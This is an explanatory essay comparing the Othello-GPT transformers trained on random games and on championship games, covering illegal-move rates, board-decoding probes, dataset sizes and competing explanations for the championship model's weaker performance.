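# Random Games and Championship Games as Training Data for Othello Transformers

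## Othello, the move-predicting models and their two sets of games

Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, that predicts the next move in an Othello game from the moves so far. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it to study the disputed question of whether a network trained only on sequences learns an internal model of the process that generates them, or only a long list of correlations. A board game is convenient for this because anyone can compute the true state of the board at every step and compare it with what is inside the network.

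Two copies of the same network were trained on different sets of games. The random-game model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and the championship model from about 112,000 games between tournament players. The random-game model's top-ranked next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 5.17% for the championship model. The board was also easier to recover from the random-game model's internal activations. These results are slightly odd, because both sets contain only legal moves and one might expect strong players' games to be better training data.

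### The rules of the game

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8 by 8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. Columns are lettered, and rows are numbered from the top. The game starts with four discs in the centre, White's on d4 and e5 and Black's on e4 and d5. Black moves first. A legal move places a disc on an empty square and must outflank at least one enemy disc, which means enclosing an unbroken straight line of enemy discs (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. Every outflanked disc flips to the mover's colour.

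Black has four possible openings: c4, d3, e6 and f5. (Li and colleagues list them as C5, D6, E3 and F4, using a mirror image of the same position.) Suppose Black plays d3. White's disc on d4 is now between Black's discs on d3 and d5, so it flips to black. White's only remaining disc is on e5, so White's reply must trap a black disc between the new disc and e5. White can play c5, which flips d5; e3, which flips e4; or c3, which flips d4 back to white.

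A player without a legal move passes. The game ends when neither player can move, which may happen before the board is full (Saint Louis University, *Othello Practice Range*). Whoever has more discs wins. Since 60 squares are empty at the start, no game exceeds 60 moves. The shortest possible game takes nine, according to TASVideos, a site that collects video-game speedruns.

A network that sees only the list of moves can easily work out which squares are occupied, since these are the central four and any square in the list. Colour is harder to work out because it can depend on the order of the moves. The sequences d3 c3 f5 e3 and d3 e3 f5 c3 differ only in the order of White's two moves, c3 and e3. In the first sequence, White's move to c3 flips d4 to white, and no later move flips it back. In the second, Black's move to f5 captures e5 before White plays c3, so White no longer has a disc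 at the far end of that diagonal, and d4 stays black. The other 63 squares end up identical, but Black can now play c4 only after the first sequence, where the move traps the white disc on d4 against Black's disc on e4. After the second, c4 is illegal because it flips nothing.

So a predictor can correctly record who has played where and still get the next legal moves wrong, because it has the wrong colour for one disc on a square where nobody ever plays. The order of moves does not always matter. For example, d3 c3 c4 and c4 c3 d3 lead to the same position. But in general, the colour of a disc depends on every capture along every line through its square, and each of those captures depended on the colours at the time.

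### The network

Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares its own token, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. A game is then a sequence of at most 60 tokens. There is no token for a pass, so when a player has to skip a turn, the sequence continues with two moves in a row by the same colour, and the only way to tell whose turn it is is from the board.

The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each. It represents each move as a list of 512 numbers, called activations, which start as values looked up for that move's token. In each layer, the attention heads combine the activations at one point in the game only with those from earlier points. After the eighth layer, a linear classifier turns the result into a probability for each of the 60 squares. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the next move in the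 recorded game, and gradient descent adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

The network learns only from that penalty. It gets no picture of the board, no rules and no information about who won. All its weights start at random, including the numbers for the tokens, so nothing initially marks c4 as a neighbour of d4. The design is the same for both sets of games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) gives its size as 25.3 million parameters. Neel Nanda hosts the two trained models in *Othello-GPT-Transformer-Lens* as files of 101 megabytes each, which matches 25.3 million parameters at four bytes each. A difference in capacity therefore cannot explain why one model does worse than the other, although one task may require more capacity.

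In the earlier *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)*, Miller Noever and Noever (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2, a network already trained on English text, on 20,000 games from an archive of 125,315 human games. The model's longest legal game stopped after 43 of the 60 moves.

### How to measure what the network has learned

The simplest measure uses only the network's output. Li and colleagues took games that the network had not seen in training, gave it the moves up to each point in the game, and checked whether the square with the highest probability was a legal next move. The illegal-move rate is the share of positions where that square was illegal.

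This measure is lenient because it ignores everything below the top choice. A network could spread a fifth of its probability over illegal squares and still score perfectly, as long as some legal square came first. The score also depends on the test positions. Li and colleagues split the championship games at random, game by game, and tournament players repeat popular openings, so many of the test games will begin with sequences that are also in the championship model's training data. This made the test behind the 5.17% figure fairly easy.

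The other measure is the board-decoding error, the share of squares that a probe gets wrong. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the network, that takes the network's 512 activations at a given layer and predicts whether a square is black, white or empty. Researchers train it on activations paired with the true board and test it on pairs held out from training (Li and colleagues held out a fifth). A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong on 52.95% of squares.

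Li and colleagues used probes of two strengths. A linear probe, softmax(*Wx*), turns weighted sums of the activations *x* into three probabilities, using a matrix of learned weights *W*. A nonlinear probe, softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), adds a layer in between and can pick up information that the network encodes nonlinearly. A stronger probe might also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Li and colleagues therefore ran both kinds on a network with random, untrained weights, and the useful figure is how much a trained network improves on that baseline. Even then, a low error shows only that the information is present in the activations. They tested separately whether the network uses it to choose moves, by altering the activations and watching the predictions change.

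### Where the games come from

Li and colleagues built the championship set by pooling two online archives of tournament play, with 7,605 and 132,921 games. They used 80% of the games for training, about 112,400, and the remaining 28,100 or so for validation. For the random set, they generated 20 million training games and 3,796,010 validation games. The random-game model therefore had about 178 times as many games to learn from. Each move is a training example and a game has at most 60 moves, so the random set provided up to 1.2 billion examples and the championship set up to 6.7 million.

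The paper is not entirely clear about how the random games were generated. It describes them as "legal but otherwise random moves", but also says that they came from uniformly sampling leaves of the Othello game tree, the branching diagram of every possible game. A leaf is a finished game, so sampling leaves uniformly makes every complete game equally likely, which choosing uniformly among the legal moves at each turn does not.

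Choosing random legal moves produces a different mix of games from drawing uniformly from the leaves of the game tree. Suppose the first player can open with A or B, and the game ends after one reply. There is one possible reply to A and three to B, so the tree has four leaves. If players choose uniformly among legal moves, half of all games open with A, and each of the three B games occurs one time in six. If leaves are drawn uniformly, all four games are equally common, and 75% open with B. A network trained on the leaf-sampled games would learn to favour B, even though both openings are legal and nobody was trying to win. In Othello, too, leaf sampling would favour moves that leave many possible continuations.

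Li and colleagues are very unlikely to have drawn leaves uniformly, and their phrase about leaves looks like loose wording. To draw leaves uniformly, a program has to weight each move by the number of complete games that could follow it. Nobody has those counts for positions near the start, and Takizawa, in *Othello Is Finally Solved*, puts the total number of possible games at roughly 10⁵⁸. Choosing a random legal move at every turn takes only a few lines of code, and others who have worked with the model describe its data this way. Nanda, in *Actually Othello GPT has a linear emergent world*, describes the games as "generated by choosing a legal next move uniformly at random", and Cao and colleagues also write of uniform-random legal play.

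This can be tested directly, because the instructions for the released code, reproduced in the repository *othello-gpt-probing*, include downloads of both sets of games. The test would be to group the games by their first few moves and count which moves come next. The opening move alone would not help, because the four openings are symmetrical, so either method gives each of them 25%.

Cao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a different file, a public collection of 990,623 random games that researchers use for probing the model. They grouped the games by their first five moves and tested whether every legal next move was equally common. No group of at least 400 games departed from equal shares at the 0.001 significance level, which is consistent with a uniform choice at each turn. This is only indirect evidence about the 20 million training games, because the file is separate from them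 and contains only games that run to the full 60 moves, which random games do not always do.

The same check showed that the opening e6 accounts for 10.78% of the games in the file instead of 25%. Whoever prepared the file had sorted the games and then cut the file off at 45 megabytes, partway through the e6 games. If the other three openings are complete and about equal in number, nearly two thirds of the e6 games are missing. Because the file was sorted, the missing games are likely to be particular continuations rather than a random selection. None of the remaining games contains an illegal move, but Cao and colleagues warn that figures for single squares may be lopsided for reasons unrelated to the model. The file contains data for studying the trained network, so the fault does not show that the network's training games had a similar gap. Li and colleagues did once deliberately remove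 an entire opening from the training games, as a check against memorisation.

### What a perfect predictor would learn from each set

The training penalty determines what the network is being pushed towards. Take some sequence of moves *h*, and let *q*(*m* | *h*) be the probability that the next move is *m* in the kind of play that produced the games. If the network gives that move the probability *p*(*m* | *h*), its average penalty at this point is

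−Σ *q*(*m* | *h*) log *p*(*m* | *h*),

with the sum running over all 60 squares. This is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A perfect predictor reproduces the habits of whoever chose the moves, whatever those habits are.

For random games, *q* gives each of the *n* legal moves probability 1/*n* and every other square zero. After the opening d3, the ideal prediction is one third each for c3, c5 and e3, and no predictor can bring the average penalty at that point below log 3, about 1.10 with natural logarithms. The ideal prediction identifies every legal move and depends only on the current board and whose turn it is, not on the order of the earlier moves. Tracking the board is therefore the most direct way to predict well, though cruder rules might do nearly as well.

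Experts do not choose evenly among legal moves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tournament players answer d3 with c5 in 70% of games, c3 in 28% and e3 in 2%. The ideal predictor for championship games gives those same probabilities, and its average penalty falls to about 0.68. This sharper prediction contains less information about the rules, because the legal move e3 gets 2%, close to the zero of an illegal move. If experts never play a legal move, perhaps because it gives away a corner, the ideal predictor gives it zero, and the training games do not distinguish it from an illegal move.

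In championship games, unlike random ones, earlier moves can also help predict the next move even when the board is known. A clumsy opening suggests weaker players, who will choose differently from stronger players in the same position. A perfect predictor of championship games may therefore give different probabilities after two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, which would always be a mistake for random games.

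Illegal moves have zero probability in both random and tournament play, so an ideal predictor of either would never rank one first, and its illegal-move rate would be zero. The championship model's 5.17% rate is therefore a failure at its own task too, even though the model prefers good moves over merely legal ones. Poor board decoding need not be such a failure, because the training penalty does not depend on whether the board can be read from the network. A network could in principle predict expert moves very well while tracking only the discs that affect what experts tend to play.

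## Measured differences in illegal moves and board decoding

### Illegal moves

The random-game model picked illegal moves 0.01% of the time and the championship model 5.17% of the time, both far below the 93.29% that Li and colleagues measured for an untrained copy of the network. Both models therefore learned most of how to pick legal moves, but the championship model picked illegal ones about 500 times as often as the random-game model.

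The network needs at least one move as input, so it makes 59 predictions in a full 60-move game. At these rates, the random-game model makes one illegal prediction in about 170 games, and the championship model makes about three per game. The figure of 170 is rough because the paper rounds the rate to two decimals. A reported 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, or one illegal prediction in about 110 to 340 games.

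The championship test covers about 28,100 games and over 1.5 million predictions, so chance in the selection of test games hardly affects the illegal-move rate. A second training run might still give a different rate, and the paper reports only one run for championship games. For random games, Li and colleagues came close to a repeat by training a network without one of the four openings. It had a rate of 0.02% on sequences it had never seen.

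The championship model, which has eight layers and 64 attention heads, has an illegal-move rate of 5.17% on expert games, about the same as a much smaller network's rate on random games. For *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained several smaller networks on over 20 million random games. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves 94.9% of the time on 500 test games, so about 5.1% of its predictions were illegal. The comparison is loose because the test games differ, but it suggests that the championship model uses little of its architecture's capacity.

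### Board decoding layer by layer

Li and colleagues trained separate probes on the activations after each of the eight layers. The table gives the board-decoding error in percent.

| Layer | Nonlinear, random-game | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, untrained | Linear, random-game | Linear, championship | Linear, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 26.7 |
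| 2 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 25.4 | 20.5 | 23.8 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 23.7 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 23.6 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 9.8 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 28.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 10.5 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 23.7 | 28.5 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 23.8 | 28.7 |
| 8 | 4.6 | 12.4 | 26.4 | 23.1 | 24.3 | 28.9 |

The nonlinear probes are most accurate at layer 7 of the random-game model, where they get 1.7% of squares wrong (about one of the board's 64), and at layer 4 of the championship model, where they get 9.4% wrong (about six). On the untrained network, their error is about 25%, or 16 squares.

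The simplest baseline for judging the six wrong squares is a predictor that always answers "empty". The paper gives two error rates for it, 52.95% in the main text and 47% in a footnote, and the first is correct. After *t* moves the board holds *t* + 4 discs. Over the 59 positions of a full game *t* averages 30, so on average 34 of the 64 squares hold a disc, and "empty" is wrong for 53% of squares. The footnote's 47% must be the share of squares that this predictor gets right. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) gives a chance accuracy of 0.46 for the same task, which is consistent with this.

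A predictor that was given the occupied squares but guessed each disc's colour at random would get half of those 34 discs wrong on average, or about 26.5% of the board, which is almost exactly the untrained network's error. The network's activations seem to contain information about where the discs are but almost none about their colours.

Garg also computed the accuracy of a predictor that knows which player placed each disc but ignores flips. It gets 80% of squares right and about 13 wrong. This baseline is more demanding than the untrained network, because a probe can beat it only if the activations contain information about captures. If the figure is similar for championship games, the championship model's activations contain a good deal of this information, since the probe gets only six squares wrong, fewer than half as many as the baseline. On the random-game model, the probes in the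 table remove about 90% of the baseline's errors. These fractions depend heavily on the probe, however. Garg's own nonlinear probes removed only 45%, apparently on the same random-game model.

After the first layer, the nonlinear probes misclassify 11.3% of squares in the random-game model and 12.8% in the championship model. The gap widens to 9.7 percentage points at layer 7. The random-game model's error falls at every layer through the seventh. In the championship model, almost all of the improvement comes by layer 3, and the error rises after layer 4, nearly returning to its layer 1 level by layer 8.

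These differences are much larger than the noise in the probes. Li and colleagues repeated the probing experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation was at most 0.10 percentage points for nonlinear probes and 0.09 for linear ones. At every layer, the gap between the two models is more than ten times the standard deviation. It is less certain which layer of the championship model has the lowest error, because the errors at layers 3 and 4 differ by only 0.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues also appear to have refitted only the probes, so the repeats do not measure how much a second championship model, trained from different starting weights, would differ from the first.

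Li and colleagues also found that the accuracy of moderately sized probes varied with how long a square had been in its current state. The probes did best on squares that had changed some moves earlier, and worse on squares that had only just changed or had stayed the same for a long time. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the network needs a while to encode a change and later partly loses that information.

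### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The linear probes' lowest error is 20.4% on the random-game model and 23.6% on the championship model, no better than Garg's predictor that ignores flips. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the problem was the choice of labels. They trained linear probes on the same random-game model to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of as black or white. The best accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%, or about one wrong square in every four boards. Without flips, Garg's predictor gets only 81% of the new labels right, about the same as for black and white, so the new labels are not simply easier to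 guess.

Encoding each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent suits the task because the network predicts both players' moves, and a legal move for either player must trap the opponent's discs between the player's own. Suppose the activations contain a number *s* for a given disc, +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *b* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *s* × *b* = +1. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it cannot multiply *s* by *b*. Since *b* changes sign on almost every move, *s* = +1 means a black disc only about half the time, and *s* alone gives a linear probe almost no information about colour. A nonlinear probe can recover black and white because it can approximate the multiplication.

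Hazineh and colleagues got nearly the same result with their own eight-layer network, trained on random games. Their linear probes reached 99.5% accuracy in layers 6 to 8 with the labels "mine" and "theirs", compared with about 75% with "black" and "white". Researchers now often use the mover-relative labels from the start, as Cao and colleagues and *MetaOthello* (2026) do.

No published work appears to have applied a mine/theirs probe to the championship model. Nanda and colleagues probed only the random-game model, and Hazineh and colleagues trained their networks only on random games. Probing the championship model this way would take little effort, since both sets of weights are public, and the result could change how the table above should be read.

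The 9.4% error may overstate how poorly the championship model represents the board. The nonlinear black/white probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, and on the random-game model its lowest error is about four times that of the linear mine/theirs probe (1.7% against 0.4%). A mine/theirs probe might also lower the championship model's error. I doubt that this would close the gap between the two models, because the same kind of probe produced both the 9.4% and the 1.7%. The labels could explain the whole gap only if whose turn it is were much harder to read from the championship model, and nobody has reported that.

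The championship model's decline after layer 4 is harder to interpret. The nonlinear probes' error on the random-game model also rises, from 1.7% at layer 7 to 4.6% at layer 8, but the linear mine/theirs probe of Nanda and colleagues is still 99.5% accurate at the last layer. That layer still encodes the board, and only the black/white version has become harder to extract. The championship model's error rises by three percentage points between layers 4 and 8, about as much as the random-game model's does at the last layer. The championship model may be losing board information in its later layers, perhaps because those layers are used to rank moves, but the same labelling problem could produce the rise.

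### Limits of the comparison

None of these measurements separates the effect of the kind of game from that of the number of games. Doing so would require networks trained on equal numbers of random and championship games. The measurements themselves also have problems.

Each model was tested for illegal moves on the kind of game it was trained on, and one test may be harder than the other. A model is more likely to pick a legal move by chance in a position with twelve legal moves than in one with two, and Li and colleagues do not report how many legal moves the positions in each test had. *MetaOthello* warns of a similar problem with training loss and top-choice accuracy, which are hard to compare between positions with different numbers of legal moves. The 5.17% also covers only positions that arise between tournament players, so it does not show how often the championship model would err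 elsewhere.

The paper does not specify which games the championship model's probes used. Li and colleagues' instructions, reproduced in *othello-gpt-probing*, include a "--championship" option that selects the championship model for probing, but they do not name the games that the probe learns from. The paper's tables have only one row for an untrained model per type of probe, which would make sense if every probe used the same games, though Li and colleagues may have run that baseline only once. If the probes used random games, the championship model was processing positions unlike those in its training, which may account for some of its six wrong squares. If they used championship games, each model processed familiar positions, but the two models were tested on different boards. The probing script should show which games they used.

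The illegal-move rate also counts only the model's top choice, and the size of the error needed to make that choice illegal differs between the two tasks. When a position has ten legal moves, an ideal predictor of random games gives each one 10%, so an illegal square that wrongly gets 11% becomes the top choice. Where experts strongly favour one move, that move might get 60%, and an illegal square would need far more probability to overtake it. The championship model's task is easier in such positions, which makes its higher error rate more striking.

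A stricter test would compare the model's top *N* squares with the *N* legal moves. Li and colleagues did this when they tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board, partly because the random-game model's top choice alone was almost always legal. The test would work poorly for the championship model, which could rank a legal move low either because experts avoid it or because the model has not learned that it is legal.

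There is good evidence that the random-game model uses the board that a probe can decode from it, though decoding alone would not show this. Li and colleagues altered the model's activations until the probe decoded a different state for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves fitted the altered board. They counted each missing legal move and each illegal move among the top *N* as an error. The alteration reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12 on boards that can arise in legal play, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that cannot. Nanda and colleagues got a similar reduction, from 2.72 to 0.10, just by adding a multiple of their probe's "mine" or "theirs" direction to the activations.

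Even the random-game model may not rely on the complete board throughout the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the model ranked exactly the legal moves at the top. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and a growing share of those are legal moves. But altering the model's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the model seems to use the board alongside any simpler rules it has.

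There are no comparable error counts for the championship model. Li and colleagues published only saliency maps for it, which show how much each square's decoded state affects the model's top move choice. The maps show that the decoded board has some influence on the model's predictions, but not how much of its play depends on the decoded board.

In Hazineh and colleagues' one-layer networks, a linear mine/theirs probe performed about as well as it did on the first layer of the eight-layer network, where it was wrong on roughly 9% of squares. But altering the decoded board did not change the predicted moves as it should have if the networks were using that board. The one-layer, one-head network had an illegal-move rate of 5.1% and a board error of about 9%, both close to the championship model's scores, although the probes used different labels. A network can therefore get scores like these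 without using the board that the probe finds. The championship model is much deeper and may well use its board, but its two scores alone are not enough to establish that.

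## Three explanations for the weaker championship model

Li and colleagues describe their two sets of games as a choice between quality and quantity, but they do not explain the gap in illegal moves. Early versions of all three explanations considered here appear in *Large language models learn to represent the world* (2023), a summary of their paper posted by the user gjm on the discussion forum LessWrong, and in the comments on that post.

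In the post, gjm guessed that the network was too small to learn both the rules and good strategy. Another user, Vaniver, replied that expert games may be compatible with several sets of rules, so the network could have learned the wrong one. During the discussion, gjm noticed how few championship games there were and came to think that this explained most of the gap. In a later review of his post, he called his first guess a substantial error.

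A third commenter argued that a network can learn the rules perfectly and still make illegal moves if it represents the current board incorrectly. The commenter was probably Gwern Branwen, a writer and independent researcher. The comment mentions "our chess GPT-2 work", and *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes Branwen's experiments with GPT-2 playing chess.

### Too few games

The championship model has 25.3 million adjustable weights and at most 6.7 million moves to learn from, or nearly four weights per move. The random-game model has about 1.2 billion moves, or about 47 per weight. A network with more weights than examples can reduce its training penalty by memorising individual games, which is of little use on new ones. Many tournament games share their opening moves, so the championship data contains fewer different positions than moves.

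In the comments, gjm mistakenly puts the difference in the number of games at "14x", probably because he dropped a digit. 20 million games is about 142 times the 140,526 in the full championship collection, and about 178 times the part used for training. The correction strengthens his argument, since the real difference is more than ten times the one he thought was enough.

His explanation also assumes the least. Almost any network does worse with less data, so the explanation doesn't require anything special about expert play. He regretted that Li and colleagues had not trained a network on a set of random games as small as the championship set, which would have tested the idea directly.

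The reason 6.7 million moves would be too few is less obvious. gjm was fairly sure that a person could work out the rules of Othello from about a thousand top-level games. But a person can see the board and expects one rule to apply everywhere on it. The network starts with no information about which squares are neighbours, so for the network the outflanking rule is 960 separate cases across the 60 playable squares. Each case is a combination of a square to play on, a direction and a number of discs to flip.

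Every legal move is an instance of at least one of these cases, so each case occurs about 7,000 times on average in the championship games. Some cases, such as flipping six discs along an edge, will be much rarer, but the games probably contain enough examples of most of the outflanking rule. The colours of the discs are likely harder to learn, because a colour can depend on a long chain of earlier captures, and there are far more than 960 such chains. If the championship model needs more games, it probably needs them mainly to learn to track the board.

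The championship model trained on 112,400 games, about 178 times fewer than the random-game model's 20 million, and its illegal-move rate is about 517 times as high. If the rate were inversely proportional to the number of games, the smaller dataset would raise it from 0.01% to only about 1.8%. By a rough calculation, dataset size could explain the whole gap only if the rate were inversely proportional to the number of games raised to the power 1.2, so that each doubling of the games cut errors by a factor of about 2.3. This is steep but possible, since a network can improve suddenly once it finds a general method. Because the 0.01% figure is rounded, exponents between about 1.1 and 1.3 all fit the published numbers.

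*A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* offers some support from chess. It describes a 50-million-parameter network that was trained to predict the text of 5 million chess games and learned to compute the board and follow rules such as castling and promotion. The network played at a rating of about 1300, so its training games cannot have been random. This suggests that a network can learn to track a board from games played with a purpose if there are enough of them, and 5 million is about 44 times the size of the championship set. The comparison with Othello is loose, however, because the chess network was twice as large and chess pieces never change colour.

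If the number of games is the main cause, a network trained on 112,400 random games should do about as badly as the championship model, and one trained on 20 million expert games should almost never choose an illegal move. The championship model should also choose far fewer illegal moves on its training games than on new ones, because it can memorise the games it was trained on. This last prediction can be tested without training another network, since the model and its games are public.

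### Too little coverage

Vaniver suggests that expert games may fit several different rule sets, because many legal moves never occur in expert play. Random play eventually includes every kind of legal move, which makes the boundary between legal and illegal moves much clearer.

The arithmetic of training shows why a missing move matters. Before the network turns its output into probabilities, it gives each square *m* a score *z*(*m*). The slope of the training penalty with respect to that score is

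*p*(*m*) − 1 for the move that was played, and *p*(*m*) for every other square.

Gradient descent raises the score of the move that was played and lowers every other move's score in proportion to the probability the network gave that move. This lowers the scores of unplayed legal moves in the same way as those of illegal moves. Only another game in which somebody plays the legal move, in the same or a similar position, can correct this.

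How long that takes depends on how often players choose the move. If a position has ten legal moves and players choose at random, each move has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 29 visits to the position. If experts play a move only once in 200 visits, the same chance takes 598 visits, and if they never play it, no number of visits is enough. A larger set of expert games would therefore help with rare moves, but not with moves that experts never play. The network can partly compensate by generalising from other positions, and the dispute is largely about how well it does so.

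A network that generalises from expert games may also pick up shortcuts, which are rules that predict well on the training games without computing the whole board but fail on other legal games. The sequences d3 c3 f5 e3 and d3 e3 f5 c3 from the first section provide an example. Both fill the same four squares, and no other legal order of the first four moves does so. Black can play c4 only after the first sequence, because d4 is then white; after the second it is black.

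If the expert games include the first sequence but never the second, because strong players do not answer d3 with e3, a network could learn the rule "when c3, d3, e3 and f5 are the only squares filled since the start, Black can play c4". The rule ignores colour and needs only a list of occupied squares, which the network can read straight from the moves, yet it is correct in every expert game. If White answers d3 with e3 and the players go on to f5 and c3, the rule still allows c4, which is now illegal. This mistake would show up quickly in random games, since White answers d3 with e3 in a third of those that open with d3.

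The example is realistic in one respect, because good players avoid White's reply e3, known as the parallel opening. Rare Pike's *Reversi & Othello Glossary* describes the opening as rare and "uncommon at high-level play", and competitive players as memorising books of openings. The glossary is a weak source because it gives no figures and illustrates the opening with d3 followed by d6, which is not a legal reply.

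Nobody appears to have published how concentrated the openings are in the championship set, though this could easily be measured by counting how many games share each sequence of the first ten moves. For the random set, part of the answer can be calculated from the rules. Each of the four openings has three legal replies, exactly one of them parallel, so about 6.7 million of the 20 million random games should begin with a parallel opening. If, hypothetically, 1% of the championship games did, that would be about 1,100 games.

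The commenters disagreed about how badly incomplete coverage would mislead a network. gjm accepted that no number of top-level games could rule out "the actual rules of Othello" plus an exception forbidding one particular stupid move in one position, but he doubted that a network would give such an odd alternative as much weight as the real rules. The third commenter replied with the example of pawn promotion in chess, where a pawn that reaches the last rank must become another piece, nearly always a queen. They predicted that a learner would have to watch far more than 1,000 grandmaster games to be sure that a pawn can also become a rook, bishop or knight, that it cannot become a king, and that promotion is compulsory. gjm added that the written rules of chess once failed to specify that the new piece must be the player's own colour.

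Othello has no special moves like promotion, and gjm thought the game was simple enough that any human observer would find the right rules. The third commenter replied that people learn to prefer simple rules, and that small children who had played few board games might not have this preference. A transformer with random initial weights doesn't have it. I think the commenter is right that we can't assume the network finds the same rules simple that people do. A rule about occupied squares may well be easier for it to learn than one about captured colours.

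Another of gjm's objections is more serious. If the championship model had learned rules that wrongly excluded some legal moves, it would play other legal moves instead, and its illegal-move rate would not rise. Overly strict rules therefore can't explain the higher rate, but overly permissive shortcuts like the one for c4 still could, because they lead to illegal moves.

Permissive shortcuts that always work in expert games can't explain the 5.17% error rate, though, because that rate comes from new games between tournament players. The shortcuts would have to fail in some expert games too. They might work in the common openings and fail in the middle game, where even tournament games soon diverge. But then training on more expert games would expose the failures, which makes this explanation hard to distinguish from having too few games. The best way to separate coverage from size is to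 test the model on games that experts would not play, where its shortcuts should fail much more often.

gjm also distinguished two ways in which expert games could lack variety. They may reach fewer kinds of position, and they may contain fewer of the possible moves in each position. He thought that neither was likely to matter as much as the number of games. Of the two, he found it particularly unlikely that seeing only good moves had taught the network a wrong rule set.

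### A different prediction task

The rules, strategy, memorised openings and the player's strength all help to predict a tournament player's next move, whereas in random games there is nothing to learn beyond which moves are legal.

Learning which moves experts prefer can reduce the training penalty much more than removing the last illegal moves. In an invented position with ten legal moves, a network that spreads its probability evenly over them has an average penalty of log 10, or about 2.30. If experts play one of the moves 60% of the time and divide the rest evenly among the other nine, learning these frequencies reduces the penalty to 1.55, an improvement of 0.75. If a network instead has the right proportions among the legal moves but puts 5% of its probability on illegal squares, removing that 5% reduces the penalty by only 0.05, about one-fifteenth as much. A network with limited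 capacity or training time would therefore reduce its penalty more by learning expert preferences first.

This is the best argument for gjm's original guess, although he gave it up himself. A full record of the board also uses a lot of the network's capacity. If the network uses two numbers per square, one for whether the square is occupied and one for who owns the disc, the record takes up 128 of the 512 numbers in each layer's activations. The random-game model has plenty of room for this because it has little else to represent. The championship model might do better to track only the discs that matter for the likely moves and use the remaining capacity to judge positions.

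There is no direct evidence that the network is too small. The random-game model shows only that it is large enough to learn the rules. *MetaOthello* trained the same 8-layer design on mixtures of games from two rule sets, with 20 million games from each. That is a demanding test of capacity, but the games were synthetic and involved no strategy, so it does not settle how much capacity strategy needs. The simplest test would be to train a larger network on the championship games. The larger network should choose fewer illegal moves if capacity is the problem. If the problem is too few games, the extra size should help little, and the network might memorise more of the games.

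Li and colleagues do have some evidence about what each model pays attention to, in the form of their latent saliency maps. To make a map, Li and colleagues start with the probability *p*₀ that the model gives to its top choice. They then change the decoded state of one square *s*, as in the tests described in the previous section, by altering the activations *x* in small steps,

*x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*,

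where *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. The probe itself stays fixed. They repeat the alteration at each layer from the fourth to the eighth, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. The model then gives its top choice a new probability *p*ₛ, and the saliency of the square is *p*₀ − *p*ₛ. A high value means that the predicted move depends on the state of that square. Doing this for all 64 squares and subtracting the average gives the map.

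For the random-game model, saliency is high on the squares that make the predicted move legal, such as those holding the discs it would trap and the disc at the far end of the line, and nearly always lower elsewhere. For the championship model, these squares usually have high saliency too, but so do many others. Li and colleagues find this reasonable because expert moves depend on complex features of the whole board.

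Perfect predictors would produce similar maps. With ten legal moves, a perfect predictor of random games gives each one a probability of 10%. If altering a disc makes a move illegal, that move's probability falls to zero, so the disc's saliency is 0.10. Altering any other disc can at most change how many other moves are legal. One extra legal move would reduce the probability to 9.1%, a saliency of only 0.009. A perfect predictor of expert games would respond to any disc that affects how good the move is, even if altering the disc leaves the move legal.

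The maps therefore fit the idea that the two models have learned different tasks, but they are much weaker evidence that this difference causes the illegal moves. A model that relied on shortcuts would also respond to squares that have nothing to do with legality, and a model that had memorised accidental patterns in too few games might do the same. The maps could distinguish these possibilities if the extra squares were the ones an expert would consider important, but Li and colleagues show example positions and do not report such a comparison.

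The method may also exaggerate the difference. It uses a probe to alter one square at a time, and the probe is less accurate on the championship model. Alterations to that model are therefore more likely to disturb other information along with the intended square, which could make the maps look more spread out than the model's real dependence on the board.

### Knowing the rules but not the board

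A model can choose an illegal move without having learned a wrong rule. The third commenter compared the network's task to blindfold blitz chess. A transformer has to work out the position from the list of moves, in a fixed number of layers, every time it makes a prediction, because it has no running record of the board to update after each move. If it gets the colour of one disc wrong, it may choose a move that would have been legal on the board it computed. In the c4 example, a model that applied the outflanking rule perfectly but mistook the disc on d4 for white would make the same mistake as a model using the shortcut.

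The commenter proposed giving the network the current board along with the moves, as he and others had decided to do for chess. He expected that a network trained to predict an expert's move directly from the board would almost never choose an illegal one. gjm agreed that a network might play better chess this way, but pointed out that giving it the board would defeat the purpose of Li and colleagues' experiment.

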